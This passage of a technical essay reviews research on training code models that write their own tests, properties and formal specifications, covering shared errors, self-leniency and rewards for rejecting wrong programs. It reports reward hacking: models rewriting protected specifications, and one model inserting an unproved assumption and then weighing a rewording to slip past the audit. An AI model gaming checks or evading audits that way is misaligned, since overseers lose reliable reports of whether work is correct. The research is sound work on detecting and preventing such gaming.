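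The main experiments trained Qwen3.6-35B, which had up to 20 turns per task and access to the verifier. In the harder task, code generation, the model had to write both the program and the proof. The share of held-out tasks that passed both verifier and audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. It rose from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, where the specifications describe fixes to real Python projects. These figures slightly overstate performance because they come from the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks. Training with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise reached 71.0% on the same DafnyBench task, so much of the gain came from the partial credit.

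Before training, 10% to 45% of the models' submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. Ma and colleagues attribute this to models rewriting specifications they had been told not to change. Failures fell during every DafnyBench run and reached nearly zero for the 35B model. The penalty thus reduced this rewriting, which the reward would otherwise have reinforced.

In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model worked this out and inserted an unproved assumption that made the verifier accept the program. The audit penalised it, and in its next turn the model considered whether a different wording of the assumption would get past the check. Comparing specifications is reliable because the original is known, but the search for forbidden commands can miss any that aren't on its list.

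An unchanged specification doesn't guarantee the intended result either. In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, the model had to produce both a verified program that captured the required behaviour and a patch for the actual project. Hidden tests checked the patch. The share of held-out attempts with a full proof peaked at 88.1%, while the share that fixed the issue peaked at 72.5%. The proof covered a separate program that modelled the fix, so the patch could still contain mistakes.

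Comparing against an original also works for property-based tests if people supply the properties. A training system could compare the properties and the generator before and after each attempt, and give no reward if either had changed. When the policy writes the properties from scratch, there is no original to compare against. The same comparison could still stop the policy from changing its properties after it sees a failure, but not from writing weak ones at the start.

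## Mistakes that the code and its properties share

Even a policy that isn't gaming its properties can write a wrong program and a property that accepts it, if both are based on the same misreading of the task. Checking whether the policy later changed its properties wouldn't reveal this, because they were wrong from the start.

In a small code-review experiment by Zietsman (2026), four AI coding tools reviewed a function that computes how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The international rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft, but the function swapped the two numbers. In all five of its reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the swapped numbers as the rule and declared the function correct. A model with this belief could easily write the same function along with the property "a jet's reserve covers at least 45 minutes", and the function would pass that check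 on every input.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, distinguish such shared errors from reward hacking and from tests that cover too little of a task the agent has understood. A shared error can occur without pressure or carelessness. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its own reading of the specification, so they can agree with each other while both contradict the specification. Generating more inputs doesn't help, because the property gives the wrong result on each of them.

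### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For anything in between, with m the share that each check misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, the joint share is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

At a correlation of 0.5, the two checks jointly miss 12%, three times as much as independent ones.

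If a model misreads 20% of tasks and writes both the program and its property from a single reading, the two share a misreading on 20% of tasks. If it reads the task separately for each, and the readings are independent, the program and property share a misreading on at most 4% of tasks. The figure is lower if a task can be misread in several ways, because the two misreadings may differ.

Some safety-critical systems run several independently developed versions of a program, in the hope that if one makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. Sion and April cite an experiment from long before language models in which Knight and Leveson showed that such versions fail in correlated ways, so separate authorship doesn't guarantee statistically independent failures.

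One reason the code and its properties share mistakes is that some tasks make a particular mistake likely. If a model has a 20% chance of misreading any task, two readings in separate conversations are both wrong 4% of the time. The model might instead have a 50% chance of misreading each ambiguous task and never misread the others. If 40% of tasks are ambiguous, it still misreads 20% of tasks on average, but two separate readings are both wrong 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5).

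Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. They had Qwen3.6-Flash write a formal specification 30 times. It produced the correct one five times and the same wrong one eight times. The wrong specification also allows −1 when a valid index exists. For the list [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6, but the wrong specification accepts −1 too. It would therefore pass a program that searches backwards and stops one position too early. (In the terms used for properties, this specification is sound but weak. Dai and colleagues call it complete but unsound.)

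At these frequencies, two fresh attempts would both give the wrong specification 7.1% of the time and both give the correct one 2.8% of the time. So if two attempts agreed on one of these two specifications, it would be the wrong one 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer among all 30 attempts would also select the wrong specification.

Dai and colleagues try to break the correlation by making the model express the task in two ways. For each task, they build two small formal languages from fragments of the model's earlier attempts. The languages differ enough in structure that the model can't translate a specification from one to the other only by renaming symbols. The model writes a specification in each language, and the system accepts them only if a solver proves them equivalent.

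With two small models, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and by 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the best alternative method. On LiveCodeBench, the new method's accepted specifications that allowed every correct reference output rejected 96.2% of buggy program variants, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

Using two languages was not enough to catch the model's mistake about the −1. When the researchers split the earlier attempts at random and built one language from each half, the model repeated the mistake in both, and the system accepted it.

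### Tests written after the faulty code

A model that has already written a program has another source of shared error, because its own code can influence the tests it writes next. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three sets of Python problems:

1. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the task description.
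2. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. If several remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest.
3. The model wrote unit tests, either from the task description alone in a fresh conversation or with the faulty program in view.
4. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

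Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults. When the model wrote its tests after the faulty program in the same conversation, they detected about 14%. The researchers also tried a fresh conversation that contained both the description and the code. The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was in each arrangement than with the description alone.

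| Model | Code added to a fresh conversation | Code written earlier in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The loss is about as large when the model reads the code in a fresh conversation, so seeing the code seems to matter more than having just written it. Tests based on both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone.

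Models that were given the code still wrote tests that detected fewer faults than tests written from descriptions alone, even when they were asked to reason first, summarise the code or verify their own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and a self-verification step, compared with 4,374 from descriptions alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. On one of the three problem sets, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the original descriptions with the code added.

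Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test merely triggered a fault, meaning its input made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, although they detected the most. So tests written with the code in view often used an input that exposed the fault but then judged the result wrongly, probably because the model took the expected output from the faulty code. The researchers also suspect poor assertions, though they didn't examine them directly.

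Properties should avoid part of this problem, because they give the model no expected output to copy. But the model can still copy a wrong rule from faulty code. If a factoriser never repeats a prime, for example, the model might write a property that forbids repeated primes. Property-Generated Solver, from He and colleagues, is meant to make checking independent of the solver's mistakes, but the agent that writes its checks also sees the candidate program.

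The detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose programs with faults that are hard to find. All the arrangements were tested on the same faults, so the comparison between them is still fair. The better arrangement missed 75% of the faults. Some of these may be misreadings that the model repeated in a fresh conversation, and others may be faults that its tests never reached.

### Fresh conversations and different models

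Sion and April tested both kinds of separation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. Two verifiers, the same model in a fresh conversation and GPT-5.5, then each wrote their own tests. The researchers measured how many of 46 seeded faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected |
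|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh conversation, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh conversation, specification first and code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code later | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier did better than the builder by a statistically significant margin, but it had other advantages besides a new conversation. It did a second round of work solely on testing, and the version that reached 95.4% also saw mutants that had survived its tests and could add tests to catch them. The result for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that a different model is useless as a verifier, because the two models may differ in ability.

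This experiment couldn't measure shared misreadings, because all 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, so it never misread the specification in a way that produced a wrong program. The seeded faults revealed behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, a payment service used keys to prevent duplicate payments, and the builder correctly tied each key to a user. Its tests did not catch a faulty version that tied each key to a login session.

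The study contains one clue about where misreadings start. Sion and April deliberately left five points of one specification open, such as whether "case-insensitive" covers letters outside the basic English alphabet. The same-model verifier that worked from the specification alone flagged this ambiguity in four of five runs. The builder and GPT-5.5 never flagged it. If a builder resolves such an ambiguity without flagging it, the same assumption can end up in both the code and the tests.

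*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared written reviews instead of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work, each with five planted errors. Ten were code modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Opus scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fresh conversation, Opus also couldn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation.

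One fresh review by Opus and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The errors found by separate sessions of the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and those found by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. Different models therefore missed somewhat different errors, but their findings were far from independent.

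Song's small effect for a fresh conversation doesn't contradict the large effect that Konstantinou and colleagues found, because the two studies used different kinds of errors. Song's errors were planted, so they didn't come from the reviewing model's own mistakes, while Konstantinou and colleagues tested models on programs that a model had got wrong by itself.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) also used natural mistakes. Coding agents carried out chains of 20 requests on real Python projects, and hidden tests identified wrong work that the agents had submitted as finished. Ten models then reviewed pairs of programs without knowing who had written them. Each pair contained one wrong and one correct program that the same agent had written for the same request.

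Three OpenAI models were more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs but only 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct programs but 45% to 61% of other models'. What looks like blindness to their own errors may therefore be general leniency towards their own code. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller preference, accepting 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear preference in accepting wrong code.

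None of the ten models could reliably tell wrong programs from correct ones, so a different reviewer would not have solved the problem. The best, Opus 5.5, judged both programs correctly in 18.8% of pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The reviewers could write and run tests while reading the code, but their tests distinguished the two programs in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the model.

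A different model is most useful when it has knowledge that the writer lacks. In Zietsman's experiment, Gemini detected the swapped fuel numbers in all five of its reviews, while OpenAI's Codex missed them every time. But in every review, all four tools missed a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Zietsman planted this handful of bugs to test the idea, so they show what can happen but not how often.

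### Whether properties catch their writer's own mistakes

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence for properties. Their method, X-PBT, runs model-written property-based tests on programs that have already passed a benchmark's unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for HumanEval and MBPP+, an extended version of the MBPP problems. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of programs that also passed a held-out private test suite still failed a property.

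Holloway and colleagues also ran a round-robin in which different models took turns writing the properties. If models wrote more lenient properties for their own programs, the failure rates should depend on whether the properties came from the program's own model or another. The researchers conclude that such self-bias does not explain their rates. This supports the view that a model can write a property that exposes its own error, which it could not do if it always repeated the misreading.

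The round-robin can't rule out errors that the models share. If every model wrongly used 45 minutes as the reserve fuel requirement for jets, each model's properties would pass the other models' programs as readily as its own, and the comparison would show no self-bias. The failure rates also don't show how many wrong programs satisfied the properties, which is the number that matters for a reward.

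Some failures may be false alarms caused by a wrong property. But a manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions, which researchers normally treat as correct.

Cuadron and Gupta's results on self-written test suites are less encouraging. Four models wrote suites from a specification alone. The researchers ran each suite on correct human-written code and, if the same model had also written an incorrect program for that request, on that program too.

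| Model | Suites that passed correct human code | Suites that failed wrong code | Projects with wrong code available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

The 83.5% for GLM-5.2 is less impressive because most of its suites also failed correct code. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted correct code most often, but they rarely caught the model's own wrong programs. Because only seven projects were involved, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. A wrong program could pass because the suite repeated the program's misreading or because the suite was too narrow, and these figures can't distinguish the two. Between 11% and 24% of the suites did not run, which may explain some of the failures on correct code.

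These studies differ in what the models wrote and in where the mistakes came from, and both differences affect how far the results apply to properties that a policy writes itself.

| Study | What the models wrote to find mistakes | Source of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway and colleagues | Property-based tests | Programs by models |
| Dai and colleagues | Formal specifications | The models' own specifications |
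| Konstantinou and colleagues | Example-based unit tests | Programs by models |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Ordinary test suites and reviews | Programs by models |
| Sion and April | A mixture of tests | Seeded faults |
| Song | Written reviews | Planted errors |
| Zietsman | Written reviews | Planted errors |

The results for X-PBT are compatible with the strong effect of context on unit tests, because a model's properties can expose some of its errors even if they would expose fewer after the model had read its faulty code. Researchers could test whether reading the code has this effect by repeating the comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues with properties in place of unit tests. I expect that properties would also expose fewer errors, but that the drop would be smaller than for unit tests.

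The source of the properties also matters. When Naziri and colleagues had an agent test large programs, 78% of its tests took their property from the documentation, similar to the better arrangement in the unit-test study, where models worked from the task description. But other people had written both the documentation and the programs, so the agent's misreadings could cause false alarms or missed bugs but could not have affected the code.

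None of these studies trained a model against its own checks. They measure the errors that a policy might bring into training. In a group that mixes correct and wrong programs, a false property that matches a misreading of the task would reinforce that misreading, just as a false example would. If every program shares the misreading, they all pass, so their scores can't correct it.

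## Paying checks for rejecting wrong programs

One remedy for weak self-written checks is to reward the policy for writing checks that pass programs known to be correct and reject programs known to be wrong. The same policy still writes both the programs and the checks. Determining which programs are correct requires an anchor, meaning evidence that the policy did not write, such as trusted tests or a reference solution.

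### A reward for telling programs apart

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* describes CURE, a system that trains one policy to write both solutions and unit tests. CURE collects 16 of each per problem and labels a solution correct if it passes all the trusted tests that came with the problem. A solution's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, so the policy's own tests don't affect it.

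The reward for a test comes from comparing a correct solution with a wrong one. The test scores +1 if only the correct solution passes, −1 if only the wrong one passes, and 0 if both get the same result. The average score is:

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Here p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, p₀₁ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and p₀₀ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a false test. The formula assumes that correct solutions pass every correct test and fail every false one. For a single test, p_u is either 1 or 0:

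| Test | p_u | Share of wrong solutions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, rejects half the wrong solutions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False, passes every wrong solution | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| False, rejects every solution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that accepts everything and a test that rejects everything both earn 0, because neither helps to tell good solutions from bad ones.

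During training, CURE estimates this reward by counting wrong solutions. A test that passes every correct solution gains a point for each wrong solution it rejects, while a test that fails any correct solution loses a point for each wrong solution it passes. Suppose that six of the 16 factorisation programs are correct and the other ten drop repeated factors. The test `factorize(10) == [2,5]` scores 0, `factorize(12) == [2,2,3]` scores 10, and `factorize(12) == [2,3]` scores −10.

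According to the paper, the simpler reward, which checks only whether a test accepts all the correct solutions, encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. In a comparison over 100 training steps on Qwen2.5-14B, the full reward produced stronger tests, but wrong solutions still passed correct tests 36.5% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the simpler reward. They passed false tests 9.1% of the time under the full reward and 14.7% under the simpler one.

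The main runs trained 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 on 4,500 contest problems. Averaged over both sizes and five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.3. When the model wrote 16 solutions and submitted the one that passed the most of its own 16 tests, the success rate rose by 9.0 points. The 37.8-point rise measures only the soundness of the tests. The 9.0-point rise also depends on their strength, because tests that every solution passes don't help to choose between them. However, part of that rise came from better solutions.

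In a further experiment, a 4B model trained with CURE wrote the tests that supplied the reward for Qwen2.5-14B. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved about as much as it did with labelled tests. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write tests that are useful for training. But the tests came from a different model, which received no reward when the larger model's programs passed and had itself learned from trusted tests.

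CURE both rewards tests for rejecting wrong programs and stops rewarding programs for passing the model's own tests. Its results therefore show that a policy can learn to write better tests once the incentive to weaken them is gone, but not that a reward for rejection would outweigh that incentive if it remained.

### Learning soundness before strength

A reference solution is a more flexible anchor than a list of trusted tests, because it gives the right output for any valid input. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* relies on one for each of its 6,318 training problems. Its method, Test Cases Scaling, also trains a single model in two roles. As solver, the model earns 1 for a program that passes all the dataset's tests. As verifier, it sees a problem and one of its own recent programs, and writes a single test. The verifier's reward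 changes during training:

1. At first, a test earns 1 if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem.
2. Once about 75% of tests meet that standard, the system shows the verifier only programs that run but fail a dataset test. A test now earns 1 only if it also makes the program in front of it fail.

The first stage uses the kind of reward that CURE warns about, and the researchers acknowledge that it can encourage trivial tests. They use it as preparation because a model new to the task earns the second reward too rarely. A 1.5B model trained on the second reward from the start earned almost nothing for many steps.

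To separate the effects of the two roles, they also trained this model on each role alone. The table shows success rates on TACO, a set of contest problems, when the model had no public tests to help it choose.

| Roles trained | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen by the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Solver | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Verifier | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% |

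Training only the solver doubled the model's single-attempt success rate but hardly made its tests more useful. Training only the verifier made the tests much more useful and slightly improved the programs. Using the verifier-only model's tests to select among the jointly trained model's programs gave a success rate of 18.8%, compared with 20.5% using the joint model's own tests. The researchers attribute the difference to the joint verifier having practised on the harder mistakes that a stronger solver makes.

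The reward for rejection also made the model's own tests more useful. With a 7B model and 16 attempts, adding those tests to the public ones raised the success rate by 0.9 percentage points after training on the first reward alone, and by 3.1 points after both stages. As in CURE, the solver's reward never depended on the model's own tests.

The verifier writes only one test per response, because the researchers expect simple scores for a batch, such as the number or share of correct tests, to encourage gaming. A property-based check usually contains several properties, so it needs a score for the whole set. *Ockhamareto* (2026) scores suites of unit tests by giving a weight of 0.8 to the share of mutants that the suite kills and 0.2 to the share of its tests that the reference solution passes. Repeating a test kills no more mutants, and adding trivial tests can raise only the second share.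 The score ignores coverage, because a test can run every line of a program and assert only that the result is not empty.

### Specifications that reject wrong outputs

The same idea works for formal specifications. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a policy write specifications for existing Dafny programs, the same task that Yan and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues rewarded strength through a yes-or-no comparison with a reference specification, whereas SpecRL counts how many wrong outputs the specification rejects.

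The researchers prepared the wrong outputs before training. A language model generated inputs for each program, the system ran the program to record the outputs, and a language model then changed each output to a plausible wrong value. For example, a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list, gives 5 for the input [3,1,4,1,5]. The wrong outputs for that input include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and the wrong output for the empty list is 99.

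A specification for this program might cover only non-empty lists and require the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects the 3 but accepts the other three wrong outputs. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects all but the 99. The reward adds four parts:

- 0.05 if the system can extract a Dafny file from the response
- 0.15 if the file compiles
- 0.30 if Dafny verifies the program against the specification
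- 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs rejected, which counts only if verification succeeded

The first specification therefore receives a reward of 0.625 and the second 0.875. A response receives 0 if it changes the program, assumes a claim without proof, or uses a plainly vacuous clause such as "ensures true".

Huang and colleagues tested the policies on 232 longer programs not used in training. With a 7B model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% before reinforcement learning to 24.3%, and the share of programs verified rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%. A reward in the style of Yan and colleagues left the rejection rate at 17.6%. So the count was the better training signal, though most wrong outputs were still not rejected.

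They then removed parts of the reward for a 1.5B model. Without the count of rejected wrong outputs, the policy earned reward only for producing a file that compiled and verified. Its rejection rate was 19.1%, compared with 22.2% under the full reward and 17.8% before training. When they kept the count but dropped the verification requirement, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the share verified fell below its starting value of 1.7%. A specification can easily reject wrong outputs if it may also reject right ones, so the reward needs both parts.

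Rewarding a policy for the number of wrong outputs its specification rejects can teach it more than comparing the specification with a single reference. One example is a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that such an item exist if the answer is true, and it rejects two of eight wrong outputs. The policy trained in the style of Yan and colleagues added that the answer must be true if the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but it rejected only five of the wrong outputs. SpecRL's policy wrote that the answer is true exactly when the list contains such an item, which rejects all eight.

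### Strengthening checks without training

A model can also strengthen a check by looking for a wrong program that passes it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built this search into PROBE, a system of agents that writes property-based tests for existing Python functions:

1. One agent proposes a property and cites evidence for it, such as a line of documentation. Another turns it into a test.
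2. If the real function passes, a third agent writes a version of the function that is wrong but should still pass the test.
3. The system runs the wrong version. If it passes, the agents write a stronger property that rejects it and still accepts the real function.
4. The cycle ends when the test rejects a wrong version, or after three rounds of strengthening.

On 82 functions with 695 mutants, Qwen3-80B alone killed 68.2% of the mutants, and PROBE with the same model killed 78.0%. PROBE's gain was 5.0 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.2 with GPT-5. PROBE has other features besides its adversarial rounds, such as a search for related functions, but leaving out only those rounds in a separate comparison lowered its scores by 7.5 to 11.6 points.

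Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used a pre-registered experiment to estimate what further rounds of test-writing add to a suite. His first attempt compared procedures that each wrote their own initial tests. But one model's initial suites for a single module killed anywhere from 50 to 168 mutants, so luck could easily distort the comparison. The second experiment froze the initial suites, five for each of four Python modules. A Critic model then saw the surviving mutants and could add tests over at most four rounds.

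When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the initial and the additional tests, the Critic rounds killed 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. In PROBE's evaluation, the full system closed only about 18% to 31% of the gap that the model alone had left. The two studies differ in many ways, but much of the difference in results is probably because Otterson's Critic was given the exact change in each mutant that the score later counted, while a separate tool made the mutants for PROBE's evaluation. His figure shows that a model can close gaps once it knows about them, but PROBE's figures are a better guide to faults that nobody has pointed out.

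Neither system changes a model's parameters, and both start from a real function that the new tests must accept. PROBE also depends on an agent proposing difficult wrong programs, because an easy one ends the cycle. In training, a policy rewarded for getting its check accepted could exploit this by proposing easy wrong programs. A designer could instead reward the policy for wrong programs that pass the check, as long as an anchor confirms they are wrong.

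### What the anchor has to supply

CURE needs no reference code, but it still needs outside supervision. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that trusted tests label the programs. If a designer instead took the majority's behaviour as correct, the reward could favour false tests over true ones. Suppose 12 of 16 programs drop repeated factors and the other four are right. The majority vote labels the 12 correct, so the false test `factorize(12) == [2,3]` earns 4 and the true test `factorize(12) == [2,2,3]` earns −4.

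Using the policy's own program as the reference has the same weakness. If the program wrongly returns [2,3] for 12, a system that alters the program's outputs, as SpecRL does, might change this to [2,2,3] and reward the check for rejecting the right answer.

A designer can detect vacuous checks without trusted tests by running them on programs that are wrong for almost any task, such as one that always returns an empty list or one that solves an unrelated problem. A check that accepts such programs is too weak. This safeguard doesn't catch false properties, though, because a check can reject all of these programs and still share the policy's misreading of the task.

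A subtler problem is that weak trusted tests can deny reward to a generated test that exposes a real bug. Suppose the trusted tests cover only factorize(10) and factorize(7), and that six programs are correct, five drop repeated factors and five return [N]. The trusted tests label all 11 programs in the first two groups correct. A generated test with the input 12 rejects the five that drop repeated factors, so it gets no reward. A test with the input 15 accepts all 11 and gets a reward of 5 for rejecting the programs that return [N].

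In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests for one problem cut the pass rate of solutions labelled correct by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection confirmed that the test was valid and the bugs were real. On other problems, generated tests failed correct code because their inputs broke the task's rules. So when a test disagrees with a label, either may be wrong. The researchers dropped a problem when too many of its tests disagreed with the labels.

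When the wrong programs come from the policy itself, it learns to write checks that catch the mistakes it currently makes. But the supply of wrong programs depends on how often the policy solves the task. If it solves a task 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 programs contain no wrong one, and every check in those groups scores 0. If it solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of groups contain no correct program. Every check then counts as passing all the correct programs, so a check that rejects everything could get the full score unless the system skips such groups.

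*ExecCritic* (2026), which trains a model to write tests for software repairs, limits this problem. It scores a test on the share of correct repairs that pass and the share of wrong repairs that fail, so a test can't score above 0.5 on a group with only one kind of repair. Test Cases Scaling avoids the problem because its reference solution is always available and it stores wrong programs from recent training steps.

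A score based on the policy's mistakes also varies with how many mistakes it makes. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains a team of agents, removes this dependence by running the tester's tests only against a reference solution. The tester gets 80% of its score for tests that the reference passes and 20% for tests that are well formed, so a trivial test can get full marks. CURE's dependence on the coder's mistakes seems the smaller problem, because all the tests for a task are run on the same programs and are scored only relative to each other.

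Wrong programs can also be too easy to reject. If nine of ten return an empty list and one drops repeated factors, the property "the output is not empty" scores 0.9 and the three full factorisation rules score 1, an advantage of only 0.1 for the strong check. With these programs, the weight on this bonus in the earlier drift example would have to exceed 6, instead of two-thirds, to stop a policy whose own programs drop factors from preferring the lenient property.

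Test Cases Scaling excludes programs that don't run, which are the easiest to reject, and Otterson's Critic received only mutants that had already survived. A designer could go further by giving more weight to wrong programs that fewer checks reject. But this makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If a correct program is labelled wrong, no sound check will reject it, so it would get the greatest weight and push the policy towards false checks.

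The remedy is hardest to apply to tasks without trusted tests, which is where self-written checks would be most useful. Where trusted tests exist, they can reward the program directly. A designer might train the policy to write checks on those tasks and then rely on its checks elsewhere, much as CURE did with its 4B model. But if the same policy kept training on tasks without trusted tests, and earned reward there for passing its own checks, the incentive to weaken them would return. A policy that could tell the two kinds of task apart might write strict checks where trusted tests exist and lenient ones where they don't. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

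### Rewarding a property and its generator

CURE's reward doesn't depend on expected outputs, so it can score a property and its input generator as a single check. A program passes the check if it satisfies the property on every generated input. If all the correct programs pass, the reward is the share of wrong programs that the check rejects. If any correct program fails, the reward is negative, with a size equal to the share of wrong programs that the check accepts.

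This example uses a correct factoriser and four wrong ones. The wrong programs return an empty list, return [N], drop repeated factors, or mishandle squares of primes (the d² < N mistake). Each check draws 100 inputs, and the rewards are averages over many runs.

| Properties | Inputs | Correct program | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, all prime | 2 to 1,000,000 | Passes | 0.25 |
| Product, order | 2 to 1,000,000 | Passes | 0.50 |
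| Product, order, all prime | Only primes | Passes | 0.25 |
| Product, order, all prime | 2 to 1,000,000 | Passes | 0.75 |
| Product, order, all prime | 2 to 100 | Passes | 1.00 |
| No number occurs twice | 2 to 1,000,000 | Fails | −0.75 |

Leaving out a rule and drawing only primes both weaken a check, and the reward penalises both. It also favours the range from 2 to 100, but only because none of these wrong programs fails solely on larger numbers. The reward can only make a generator thorough enough to catch the faults in the collection.

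Random inputs make scores noisier than fixed examples do. Over the full range, 100 draws occasionally catch the fault with squares of primes, and the same check then earns 1 instead of 0.75. Running each check several times would reduce the noise but take more computation. A single score also doesn't show whether the property or the generator is weak. To find out, the training system could also run the property on inputs it supplies itself, and test the generator by measuring how often the generator's inputs make a wrong program's output differ from the reference.

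Running the property on trusted inputs can also expose a false property that the generator hides. CURE's formula assumes that a correct program fails every false test, but a correct program can pass a false property if the generator never draws an input that violates it. For example, "no number occurs twice" is false for 12, but the correct factoriser passes if the generator draws only primes. This property and generator would earn 0, since all four wrong programs pass too. If the same check also included a useful property, however, the pair could earn a positive reward, and the false property would go unnoticed until someone used it with a better generator.

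## Giving the properties and the code to different writers

When checks are rewarded for rejecting wrong programs, one policy still writes both the checks and the code. Another remedy is to give the two jobs to different writers, so that whoever writes the properties has no stake in the program. The writers can differ in several ways, each of which guards against different problems.

### Five kinds of separation

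- **Context:** the property writer never sees the code.
- **Order:** the property writer finishes before the coding starts.
- **Reward:** the property writer earns nothing when the program passes, and the code writer earns nothing when the properties score well.
- **Weights:** two models with separate parameters do the two jobs.
- **Time of training:** the property writer is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay the same while the code writer trains.

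| Separation | An output or condition fitted to the code | Co-adaptation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Blocks it | Doesn't block it | Reduces it |
| Order | Blocks it | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it |
| Reward | Doesn't block it | Removes the incentive for easy checks | Doesn't block it |
| Weights | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it | Reduces it if the models' mistakes differ |
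| Time of training | Doesn't block it | Stops the checks from weakening | Doesn't block it |

A property writer who can't see the program can't copy its output or pick a condition because the program happens to satisfy it. Finishing the properties first has the same effect, but the code writer may then read them. If the properties wrongly include "no number occurs twice", a code writer who might have factorised correctly could drop repeated factors to comply. To avoid this, a designer can hide the checks from the code writer. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) does something similar with one model in both roles, hiding the reference solution and the verifier's internals from the model when it repairs software.

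The DeepMind experiment showed that using separate contexts or writing the tests first does not prevent the tests and the code from co-adapting. In that experiment, MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests by rewarding the tests and the code separately, without using a second model.

Using separate weights for the model that writes the checks and the model that writes the code doesn't remove the incentive to write weak checks. In the earlier drift example, the expected reward was 1 − 0.6q, where q is the share of strong checks. If both models receive that score, the check writer can still raise its reward by lowering q, even if the two never communicate.

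### Two models with opposed rewards

*Code-A1* separates the weights and sets the two rewards against each other. It starts two models from the same checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Coder and trains them on 9,688 hard programming questions. The test model first gets some supervised training in the required format. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The code model sees the question and writes eight programs.
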